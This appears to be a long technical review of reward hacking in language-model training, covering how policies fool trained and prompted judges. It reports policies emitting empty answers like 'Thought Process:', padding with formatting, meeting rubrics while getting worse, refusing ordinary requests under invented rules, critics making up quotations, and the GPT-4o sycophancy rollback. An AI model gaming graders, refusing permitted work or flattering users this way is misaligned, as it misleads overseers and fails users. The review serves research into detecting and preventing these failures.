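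Policies sometimes exploit a shortcut that a developer wouldn't think to check. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Tests for length, lists and flattery would have missed this, and the policy kept exploiting it until training collapsed.

### What more labels can buy

If the problem is gaps in the labels, developers could collect more. Gao and colleagues found that reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Using four times as many labels raised the gold score considerably, but training on the same labels four times made no difference. Above the 2,000-comparison threshold, more labels led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation, though they found no simple formula for the improvement.

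Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, offer one. With M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K, the best achievable gain in gold score grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

The log M term arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. Under the paper's assumptions, the labels contain no information about any others, so a policy can do no better than pick the best of the answers compared. If quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the best of m random answers is on average about σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so the gain grows only in proportion to √(log m). The limit from K has a similar form, σ√(2K), and does not depend on the labels.

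This growth is slow, since increasing the number of comparisons a hundredfold, from 3,000 to 300,000, raises √(log M) by only about 25 per cent, from 2.83 to 3.55. It also implies that developers should let the policy move further only as fast as log M grows, since moving it faster risks overoptimisation.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, Qwen3 reward models of up to 4 billion parameters and 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They selected or reweighted sampled answers instead of training a policy. The formula accounted for at least 94 per cent of the variation in peak gold scores in every setting. For the smallest reward model, however, using log M instead of the square root of log M worked about equally well. The evidence that returns diminish quickly is therefore stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

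Fresh labels on the policy's latest answers, the remedy for staleness, also bring diminishing returns. Suppose developers cover the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each. If α and β stay the same, every round adds (d/k)[α − β log(d/k)], and the total is

R = d(α − β log d) + βd log k

The last term is the benefit of fresh labels. Three rounds add about 1.1βd, and nine add twice that. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) similarly found, in simulations with a gold reward model, that overoptimisation shrank from round to round but the improvement began to level off after three.

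The content of labels may matter more than their number. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for a human expert. When the reward model learned only the expert's scores, the policy overoptimised against it within 200 steps in every round, even after fresh labels had corrected it. A reward model that learned to reproduce the expert's entire written assessment of the same number of stories resisted overoptimisation much better, and the resulting policy was as good as one trained on the expert's own scores.

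A score alone can be consistent with many explanations, and a written assessment rules out many of them. Leaving out the labels didn't prevent overoptimisation, which also happened quickly when training against the same Qwen3 model with only a grading prompt.

### Judges trained on a larger model's grades

Liu and colleagues updated the gold-model design in their study of reasoning judges. They used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and fine-tuned Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters on its grades. Some of these judges graded immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's reasoning, then underwent reinforcement learning that rewarded grades close to the gold judge's.

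The researchers then trained three policies, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B, for up to 1,200 steps. At intervals, the gold judge graded the policies' answers to 1,000 prompts held out from training.

All the policies trained with non-reasoning judges ended up severely hacking the reward. Most of them eventually earned the maximum reward of 9 from the judge used in training, while the gold judge's grades collapsed. With larger training judges, the gold judge's grades generally peaked higher and fell later, but they still fell with the largest one. Liu and colleagues also tried a KL penalty at four weights with the Llama policy and the largest judge, and the policy hacked the reward at every weight.

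The gold score kept rising for policies trained with reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters, but policies trained with a 1.7-billion-parameter reasoning judge still got worse eventually. The table compares some of the judges, with agreement scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement with the gold judge and 0 is no better than chance.

| Judge | Agreement with gold judge | Gold score during policy training |
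|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rose, then fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Rose, then fell |
| 4B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| 8B, imitated the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Kept rising |
| 4B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Rose, then fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Rose, then fell |

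A judge's agreement with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers did not reliably predict what would happen in training. Policies still learned to exploit the judge with rubrics, which agreed with the gold judge most closely. The 4B judge that had imitated the gold judge's reasoning agreed with it less than either 14B judge did, but the gold judge's scores for policies trained against the 4B judge kept rising.

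The best 8B judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning before each grade. Versions that wrote about 200 or 43 tokens produced worse policies on average, and reward hacking was more severe with the shortest reasoning.

### What the policies had learned

The gold score rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps, then sharply. When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that the policies had learned to fool the judge. In the 100 examples they inspected, the Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge consistently refused ordinary requests, cited an invented rule against them and praised its own refusal.

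The gold judge gave these refusals high grades. Its instructions already warned it about answers written to manipulate the score, because the researchers had seen such answers in preliminary runs. They rewrote the instructions several times to target this trick, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

The gold score was wrong too. The gold model defines quality in this kind of experiment, and it gave the policy an excellent score. Someone had to read the answers to find out that the policy had stopped doing what users asked. A developer who ended the run at step 600 would probably have seen only modest progress and no sign of the trick.

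### From a small judge to larger ones

Liu and colleagues then entered the Llama policy in Arena-Hard-V2, a public benchmark with different prompts. Its judge, GPT-4.1, compares each answer with one from a baseline model. In creative writing, the policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90 per cent of the time, which ranked it above far more capable models, including Gemini 2.5 and o4-mini. It scored only 39 per cent on the benchmark's difficult prompts, many about software and mathematics.

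A second Llama policy, trained with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91 per cent in creative writing and 86 per cent on the difficult prompts, about level with OpenAI's o3. Its answers misrepresented what the user had asked for, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat the made-up requirements as real.

The tricks the policy learned from a much smaller trained judge also worked on gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1. Liu and colleagues had not fine-tuned either model as a judge, and neither had given the policy any reward during training. Both graded in response to a prompt, as a direct scorer does. A developer who switched from the trained judge to one of these models would have kept the same weakness.

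The evidence for gpt-oss-120b is less surprising than it looks, because the small judge was trained to imitate its reasoning and may have picked up its flaws. That would also explain why the gold score fell with reasoning judges that weren't trained on the gold judge's reasoning. The policies may have exploited flaws in those judges that the gold judge didn't share.

GPT-4.1's failure is better evidence of a shared weakness because that model wasn't used to train the small judge. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and models from one company tend to make similar mistakes. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, because GPT-4.1's results are easier to reproduce. Their study therefore can't show whether the trick works on other companies' models. The two Qwen policies also scored lower on the benchmark than the Llama policy.

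Because gpt-oss-120b supplied all the grades, the experiment shows that trained scorers can have serious flaws even when no new human labels are used. It can't measure what human labels would have added.

### A conflicting result on reasoning

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about reasoning judges. Their gold judge was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes, which it did 79 per cent of the time. They trained Qwen3 judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on its verdicts, then used those judges to train policies to write stories.

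At every size, reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often than judges that answered immediately. Yet in seven of eight matched comparisons, the judges that answered immediately produced policies with a higher peak gold score, and in five the advantage was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings. Policies trained with reasoning judges also lost about twice as much gold score between their peak and the end of training. In one test, a judge that agreed with the gold judge 79.2 per cent of the time produced a better policy than a later version that agreed 82.3 per cent of the time.

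The two studies conflict less than they seem. Raychev and colleagues trained their reasoning judges only on the gold judge's verdicts, not its reasoning, and Liu and colleagues' judges trained that way also failed. The main runs also lasted only about 460 steps, so the judges without reasoning may not have had time to fail as badly as they did in the longer runs. Both studies found that larger judges without reasoning led to higher peaks, and that agreement with the gold judge didn't reliably identify the best scorer.

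The gold score may also be misleading here. In one setting, 94 per cent of the stories from the best policy trained without a reasoning judge began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time can't detect this repetition across the full set. The researchers also had a larger Qwen3 model compare 80 pairs of stories from two of the settings. It chose the story from the policy trained without a reasoning judge 42 times, which is too close to half to show which kind of policy wrote better stories.

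### When human approval is the flaw

Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments leave out errors in the labels, which can differ from what people really want, for instance when a rater picks an answer that only appears good. The experiments can't detect such errors because they use a gold model to define quality. OpenAI appears to have run into this problem in April 2025.

On 24 April OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update four days later.

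According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the GPT‑4o update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes on ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that the votes probably contributed because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier that week, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

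OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that separates the votes from the other changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the votes contributed. It also didn't explain how it turned the votes into a reward. The case does fit Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when users rate the answers to their own prompts.

The checks before release had a similar weakness. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But such trials rely partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, so their results were likely to favour the behaviour that the new reward had encouraged. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users had responded well. It later called this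 the wrong decision and said it would add tests for sycophancy. More votes would not have helped, because they would only have measured the same approval more precisely.

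## How policies exploit models queried directly

A policy can learn to exploit a prompted judge even though the judge was never fitted to users' votes. Liu and colleagues trained policies against a much smaller, fine-tuned judge, and the exploits those policies learned also worked on two prompted models. When a prompted model supplies the reward itself, policies learn to exploit its flaws directly.

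### Empty answers

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu et al., 2025) reports the crudest example, a training run that collapsed. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 30,000 questions. The judge was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with no extra training for judging. It received the question, the policy's answer and the correct answer, and replied YES or NO. This should be easier than grading a poem or a piece of advice, because the judge only has to compare two answers.

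The policy stopped answering the questions. When the researchers gave it 5,000 new ones, 94 per cent of its outputs consisted only of the words "Thought Process:", and most of the others were similar openings, such as "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90 per cent of these outputs. The KL penalty in the training objective, with a weight of 0.01, was too weak to prevent this.

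Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten empty responses to questions from five test sets. The responses were a blank space, three punctuation marks, two opening phrases and the word "Solution" in four languages. The table shows the percentage of these responses each judge accepted, on average and for the worst combination of response and test set. The last column shows how well each judge agreed with people on ordinary answers, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

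| Judge | Average accepted | Worst case | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 66.8 | 90.9 | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.6 | 31.0 | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuned on 160,000 labels | 1.1 | 11.5 | 0.91 |
| The same, with 20,000 truncated answers added | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.90 |

The judge from the collapsed run agreed with people almost as often as GPT-4o did, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have exposed the problem, because few ordinary answers consist of only a colon. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted 12 per cent of the empty responses overall, but 58 per cent of the blank ones on one set of mathematics problems. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer judges may do better.

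Within the Qwen2.5 family, the 7B and 14B models accepted fewer empty responses than the 32B and 72B models. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem and then compare the correct answer with their own solution instead of the policy's. To test this, they removed the question from the prompt so that the judge had nothing to solve. The 72B judge's false-positive rate fell from 88 per cent to zero on school mathematics, but only from 62 to 50 per cent on a more general set of reasoning questions. A judge of advice or fiction would still need to see the question. Telling the judge to reason first and taking the majority of five verdicts lowered the 72B model's overall false-positive rate from 67 to 51 per cent but raised the 7B model's from 13 to 40.

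Training the judge worked. The researchers started with 160,000 answers that the 72B model had labelled as right or wrong, added 20,000 answers cut off after the first sentence and labelled NO, and fine-tuned a 7B and a 32B model on all of them. Both models accepted the ten empty responses less than 1 per cent of the time, although none of the ten appeared in the training data. Most of the 7B model's improvement seems to have come from the original 160,000 answers, since a model trained on those alone accepted the empty responses only 1.1 per cent of the time.

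This repair brings back a trained scorer, with a label set and a fitting step, so the source of the labels matters again. They came from the same model that had accepted "Thought Process:" as an answer, so any less obvious bias in its verdicts could pass to the new judges. Training a judge to check answers doesn't by itself prevent this kind of error. General-Verifier, which other researchers had fine-tuned for that purpose, accepted "Thought process:" on 87 per cent of a set of competition problems. Zhao and colleagues tested their new judges only on fixed inputs, so a policy in training might still learn to exploit a flaw in them.

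### Headings and bullet points

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that turned up by accident in one of 16 training runs. In that run, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters was trained only on general-knowledge questions, with GPT-4o comparing its answers with the correct ones. After about 400 steps with nothing unusual, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted on a separate set of factual questions rose from about 5 to about 95 per cent over a few hundred steps.

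The policy hadn't learned the facts. GPT-4o accepted 31 per cent of a sample of 150 answers from the end of training, but 85 per cent of those it accepted did not contain the correct answer. Only 6.7 per cent of the full sample contained it. The acceptance rate was much lower in this sample than on the training curve, which Su doesn't explain, but it was still about six times the untrained model's rate.

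The layout had changed, and the policy now used headings, bold type, bullet points and invented sections called "Key context". Su had GPT-4o reformat other models' answers in a similar way without changing their content, and GPT-4o then accepted 7 to 13 percentage points more of them. The gains were larger when a different OpenAI model did the rewriting, which suggests that GPT-4o wasn't simply favouring its own wording. Reformatting the policy's answers to its training questions made them slightly less successful, probably because the policy had already found a layout that suited this judge better.

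Controlled tests had already shown that many judges favour formatted text. Su's case shows how far a policy can exploit such a preference, even when the judge's prompt contains the right answer. But this happened in only one of 16 runs. A flaw matters only if the policy happens to find it, and *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) includes this condition in its forecasts.

Su replaced the long grading prompt with a five-line version and has not seen the problem since. This is weak evidence that the new prompt fixed it. If each run has a 1 in 16 chance of finding the exploit, the chance that another 16 runs all miss it is (15/16)^16, or about 36 per cent. Su reports many more runs than before but doesn't say how many, and also made the judge's output less random when changing the prompt.

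### Wrong answers that read well

In most uses of direct scoring, the judge has no correct answer to compare with. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, studied this case with school mathematics problems, so that the researcher could check the answers even though the judge couldn't. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The study paired them with eight judges from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families, with up to 8 billion parameters, in 12 combinations. Each judge read a problem and a solution and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the final result was correct. The reward came from the probabilities of those two answers, much as Lee and colleagues used the probabilities of grades.

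The table gives results for the smaller policy after 150 steps of GRPO, on 200 problems held out from training. The last column is the rise in the judge's acceptance rate for wrong answers by late in training, divided by the share of wrong answers it rejected at the start. For example, the Qwen2.5 7B judge accepted 16 per cent of wrong answers at first and 47 per cent later, which gives (0.47 − 0.16)/(1 − 0.16), or 0.37.

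| Judge | Answers accepted (%) | Answers correct (%) | Fooled share |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 62 → 100 | 33 → 2 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 68 → 100 | 33 → 9 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 59 → 94 | 33 → 21 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 → 91 | 33 → 11 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57 → 91 | 33 → 25 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 60 → 88 | 33 → 30 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 47 → 58 | 33 → 33 | 0.37 |

No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points, about one standard error, at any stage with either policy. To test whether the judges' rewards were the cause, Wang repeated the training with the correct answers as the reward. The larger policy's accuracy then rose by 5.4 points, so the judges' rewards explain its earlier lack of progress. The smaller policy gained 2.2 points, which could be chance, and it may have been unable to learn much from any reward in 150 steps.

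Within each family, larger judges were harder to exploit. Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training were also generally exploited less during it. The correlation was −0.69, though with only 12 pairings the true value could plausibly lie anywhere between −0.94 and −0.14. Size was a poor predictor across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters range from 0.37 to 0.85 in the last column.

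The answers that the policies wrote during training became more accurate in 11 of the 12 pairings, so a developer watching these runs might well have thought they were going fine. Wang checked four of these pairings and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent. During training, a policy picks its words partly at random, so it makes mistakes that its single most likely answer would avoid. For the larger policy with the Qwen2.5 3B judge, the accuracy of random samples rose by 23 points, while the accuracy of the most likely answer rose by 3.5 points, well within the margin of error.

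The wrong answers contained no tricks that a reader would notice, so tests for length, flattery or lists would have found nothing. Answers that fooled a judge were usually shorter than wrong answers that didn't. One solution correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures but added these up to 31 instead of 41, and the Qwen2.5 7B judge gave it a reward of 0.82. Among 220 such answers, the first mistake was most often a wrong plan (127), followed by an arithmetic slip (54) and a misread quantity (28).

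*More Convincing, Not More Correct* gives a limit on how bad this can get. A judge accepts some share of the correct answers and some share of the wrong ones:

acceptance = accuracy × (share of correct accepted) + (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong accepted)

The gap between the judge's acceptance rate and the policy's accuracy is largest when the judge accepts every answer, and it then equals 1 − accuracy. In the self-grading experiment on school mathematics, the gap reached 74 of a possible 80 points. When the same model could reason before answering, it was right 84 per cent of the time at the start, and the gap was about 9 points. The danger is greatest on tasks where the policy is usually wrong, which are also the tasks where it most needs improvement.

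Other judges in that experiment accepted many of the same wrong answers. The share of the policy's wrong answers that a Gemma judge accepted rose from 76 to 92 per cent, although Gemma had played no part in the training. A panel that required approval from a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge still accepted 55 per cent of the wrong answers. Wang found less carry-over between judges. Answers that had fooled the Qwen2.5 1.5B judge rarely fooled a Llama judge, but some of those that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges did. A second judge is probably more useful when the first one is weak.

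### Meeting the criteria and getting worse

A medical question may have many acceptable answers, so developers often give the judge a rubric. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways this can go wrong. The judge may credit criteria that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet them and still be worse.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5 7B on medical and science questions, with either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger gpt-oss-120b as the judge. Every 25 steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the policy's answers to 300 test prompts in each subject. The researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited by the training judge that all three models rejected, weighting each criterion by its importance in the rubric. Counting only newly credited criteria separates what the policy has just learned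 from the faults it had from the start.

With GPT-4o-mini, the rejected share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science, so by the end most of the new credits were for things the policy hadn't done. With gpt-oss-120b, the share stayed between 15 and 28 per cent, with no upward trend. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the policy trained with gpt-oss-120b was still improving when training ended.

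GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many mistakes as the better judge, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. In 36 per cent of the mistakes, the judge gave credit for a criterion with several parts when the answer met only some of them. In 35 per cent, it gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in the remaining 29 per cent it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic.

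The second problem remained even with the better judge. The three checking models compared the medical policy trained with gpt-oss-120b with the untrained version. They preferred the trained policy on 86 per cent of prompts when given the rubrics, but preferred the untrained version on 78 per cent when judging overall quality without them. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.1 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9.

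Those preferences also come from language models, so they aren't conclusive evidence of quality. But many judges favor longer answers, and here they chose the shorter ones, so a simple length bias is unlikely to explain the result.

Mahmoud and colleagues think the rubrics are at fault. About 90 per cent of the weight went to criteria that reward an answer for containing something, and 9 per cent to criteria that penalise errors or unwanted content. A policy can satisfy the first kind by adding facts, disclaimers and headings. It is much easier for a rubric writer to list what an answer should mention than every way it might mislead. HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are also imbalanced, but less so, with 76 per cent of the weight on content that should be present. The researchers didn't train a policy on rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

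If they are right, this bias is unusually easy to trace. Anyone can find it by reading the rubrics and adding up the weights, because it doesn't come from raters or pretraining.

The researchers also offer a way to tell when to stop training without running three more judges. The policy writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The closer the two probabilities are, the more of the rubric the policy has absorbed. In all four runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the stronger judges' scores. The training judge's own score kept rising until about the end, so it did not show when to stop in the two runs with GPT-4o-mini.

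### A scorer that stays the same

A prompted judge doesn't go stale, but its flaws also persist if its weights and prompt stay the same. Su had GPT-4o judge the same answers five times, and 95 to 97 per cent of them received the same verdict every time. A layout that earns an undeserved reward at step 400 of training will almost certainly earn it again at step 500.

A small, steady scoring error can do more damage than a much larger one that keeps changing direction. In a simplified model, each training step changes the log-odds of a shortcut in proportion to the undeserved bonus it earns, and one step's bonus adds 0.01. After 400 steps, the log-odds have risen by 4, and a shortcut that appeared in 1 per cent of answers appears in about 36 per cent. If the bonus instead switched at random between +0.01 and −0.01, the typical change after 400 steps would be 0.01 × √400, or 0.2, and the shortcut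 would still appear in only about 1 per cent of answers.

The same reasoning applies to a trained reward model for as long as the developer keeps it frozen.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that strong enough optimisation will exploit the flaws in any fixed source of reward, however intelligent, unless something else in the training prevents it. In every set-up they tried, a policy that trained alone on a judge's rewards learned to exploit the judge. The claim about scorers in general is still a hypothesis. The policy had only partly exploited Wang's best judge after 150 steps, and a developer who stops training early enough may avoid the worst exploitation.

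### Training against an opponent

The Google DeepMind team proposes debate as the "something else". Brown-Cohen, Kenton and their colleagues trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on hard competition mathematics, using the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a frozen judge with no answer key. They sampled eight verdicts on each answer and used the share in favour as the reward, r.

Without an opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The policy learned to insert comments written to look like the judge's own. About 90 per cent of its answers contained them by the time training was 30 per cent complete. It also declared problems flawed and relied on an authoritative tone. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

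In the debate version, a second player writes a critique of each solution before the judge decides. The critic's reward is 1 − r, so it is rewarded when the judge rejects the solution. One model learns both roles under different prompts, and only its solutions are used after training.

Peak accuracy was 72.6 per cent without the critic, 74.7 per cent with it, and 77.3 per cent when the reward came from the true answers. The critic therefore recovered 2.1 of a possible 4.7 points, or about 45 per cent. The gain is small, and the team attaches more importance to the fact that, with the critic, accuracy then stayed near its peak instead of falling. A method that keeps accuracy near its peak is more useful to a developer without an answer key, who can't tell when the peak occurs.

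The critic also learned ways to sway the judge. In early trials its critiques grew longer and longer, it won almost every debate, and accuracy collapsed, so the team had to limit critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Even then, the critic used bold type and capitals, claimed that solutions contained irrefutable flaws, and quibbled over the wording of problems. When the team weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning, the critic routinely made up quotations. One version of the critic's prompt instructed it to confirm correct solutions, but it learned to attack them anyway because the reward depended only on winning.

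The caps have a drawback, since some errors take more than 150 words to explain. Training the critic to tell the truth was also hard. In a separate test, the team rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict, whether that was for or against the answer, and it improved only slowly.

Using a fixed model as the critic gave results no better than using no critic, which fits the idea that a fixed scorer needs to be paired with something that changes as the policy does. Having the judge compare two solutions let the policy exploit it even faster. For the weakened judge, adding a turn in which the policy answered its critic recovered much of the lost accuracy.

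These results all come from problems with a single right answer. The team expects debate to be harder where correctness is disputed, because it will be harder for the judge to distinguish a sound argument from a persuasive one. Debate also takes more training steps. The critic comes from the same model as the policy, so it seems unlikely to flag a value or mistaken belief that the two share.

### Scoring on part of the rubric

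*Rubric Dropout* describes a defence that keeps the judge and needs much less compute. At every training step, the developer leaves a random 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric's criteria out of the score. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. The judge grades the full rubric in one call anyway, so the method requires no extra grading.

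Randomly omitting rubric criteria makes a narrow advantage less dependable than a broad one. Suppose two answers each beat their group's average by 1 point on the full rubric. The first gets its whole lead from one criterion, and the second leads by 0.1 on each of ten. If the developer drops each criterion independently half the time, both lead by 0.5 on average. But the first answer's lead is either 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of 0.5, while the second's has a standard deviation of √(10 × 0.1² × 0.25), or about 0.16. A shortcut that satisfies one criterion therefore gives the policy a much noisier signal than general improvement does. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

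The policies were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini judged their answers during training, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 provided the gold score. Dropping some of the judge's criteria hardly changed the best gold score a policy reached, but it reduced the decline that followed. Dropping half the criteria raised the 8B model's average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 28.2 to 30.1 per cent on medical questions and from 50.4 to 57.4 per cent on science. The 4B model had the largest medical gain, 3 points. Dropping 60 per cent of the criteria did slightly worse than dropping none, probably because the remaining criteria covered too little of what makes an answer good.

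Dropout reduced the decline but didn't stop it. By step 600, the 8B model's gold score on science questions had fallen 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with it. This roughly matches the calculation above, since a shortcut keeps its average advantage under dropout and only becomes less reliable. If GPT-4o-mini accepts a vague answer on every criterion, leaving out half the criteria makes no difference. Dropout also can't penalize errors that the rubric doesn't cover.

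Near-duplicate criteria also weaken dropout. If three criteria all reward a clear structure and the developer drops each with a probability of one half, all three disappear only one time in eight. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them as a block raises this to one time in two. Block dropout improved the gold score further in both subjects and at every model size.

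## Which flaws a policy finds first, and whether training the scorer helps

A policy can exploit a scorer's flaw only if it sometimes writes the kind of text that triggers it. A developer therefore can't tell from a list of flaws which ones will do damage, as Su's 16 runs showed.

### Exposure

In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) predicted which flaw a policy would exploit first from a quantity they call exposure:

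exposure = answers per training step × policy's rate of producing the pattern × judge's false-positive rate for it

This is the number of undeserved rewards that the pattern can expect to earn per step when training begins.

The policy was a small Qwen2.5 model that solved mathematics problems, and the judges could see the correct answers. The researchers studied 14 patterns that contain no mathematics, including a lone opening brace, random characters, the words "Thought process:" and a bare claim that the answer is correct. They measured each judge's false-positive rate on each pattern by submitting the pattern as the answer to 471 problems, and they measured how often the policy produced each pattern by sampling it thousands of times.

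The original policy almost never produced these patterns. Only 19 of its 174,760 sampled answers matched any of them, so even a judge that accepted all 19 would have given an exposure below 0.03. The researchers therefore added the patterns by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, after replacing 0.3, 1.2 or 4 per cent of these with each pattern. Across three versions of the policy, each pattern was used once at each rate. Together the patterns replaced about a quarter of the examples, so the experiment shows what happens after a policy has learned them, but provides little evidence about how it would learn them in ordinary training.

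The main experiment had 36 runs of 300 steps, with seven judges and 256 answers per step. Policies exploited the judge in 12 of the runs. The first pattern they exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest production rate in only two. These 12 runs shared three starting policies, so they are not fully independent.

Six further runs were a harder test of exposure, with the predictions recorded before training. In two of them the judge was Qwen2.5 7B, which accepted "Thought process:" on 86 per cent of problems and the brace on 69 per cent. At the start of one of these runs, the policy wrote the brace in 2.5 per cent of its answers and "Thought process:" in 0.7 per cent, for exposures of about 4.3 and 1.5. The brace took hold first, by step 40, and the same happened in the other run. Exposure correctly predicted the pattern in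 all six runs, although in each run either the judge's rate or the policy's rate alone favoured the wrong one.

False-positive rates are still useful. In the core runs, exposure ranked a pattern that the policy exploited above one that it didn't about 97 per cent of the time, and the false-positive rate alone did so 94 per cent of the time. Ranking patterns by the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did worse than chance.

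The false-positive rate also matters more as training goes on. In both runs with Qwen2.5 7B, "Thought process:" had replaced the brace by step 300. This judge accepts a brace 69 per cent of the time, so once most answers in a group are braces, any answer with a higher acceptance rate scores above the group's average.

Blocking a known flaw delayed exploitation only briefly. Lyu and colleagues repeated two of the runs with a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited another pattern instead, 10 or 20 steps later than before.

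### Why exploitation happened only on hard prompts

All 12 runs that showed exploitation used hard problems, which the original policy had solved once or twice in eight attempts. None of the 12 runs on easy problems, which that policy had solved five to seven times, showed exploitation.

Much of this follows from how GRPO works. Suppose the judge accepts a share q of the answers in a group, and each accepted answer earns a reward of 1. The average is then q and the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), so an accepted answer gets a weight of

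(1 − q)/√(q(1 − q)) = √((1 − q)/q)

An accepted answer has a weight of 2.6 if the judge accepts one answer in eight, and 0.58 if it accepts six in eight. Early in training, the vulnerable judges accepted about 21 per cent of answers to hard problems and 64 per cent of answers to easy ones, so an accepted brace counted about 2.6 times as much on hard problems as on easy ones.

A pattern must also do better than the policy's ordinary answers. If the judge accepts it with probability f, its average weight is

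(f − q)/√(q(1 − q))

For a pattern that the judge accepts 63 per cent of the time, this is about +1.0 on hard problems and slightly below zero on easy ones, where an honest attempt succeeds just as often. By the same arithmetic, any flaw in a judge is more valuable to the policy when the judge rejects most ordinary answers.

The hard and easy problems came partly from different collections, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

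### Biases added on purpose

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* covers features that look more natural than a lone brace, which any reader would spot, on tasks with no single right answer. Its test environment, CHERRL, adds a known bias to a judge. One copy of a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model scores each answer against a rubric from 0 to 1. Another copy checks for a chosen feature, and answers that have it earn a bonus of 0.5. CHERRL records the rubric score and the bonus separately, so the researchers can see when the policy starts to earn the bonus.

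Qwen3 4B was trained on instruction following and on medical questions, with one bias added per run as a bonus for answers with a particular feature. Hacking was considered to have started at the step where the bonus had pulled the total reward clearly above the rubric score and the feature had become common among the top-scoring answers.

| Added bias | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
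| Warm closing remarks | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| A stock closing phrase | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | Instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A three-part layout | Instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
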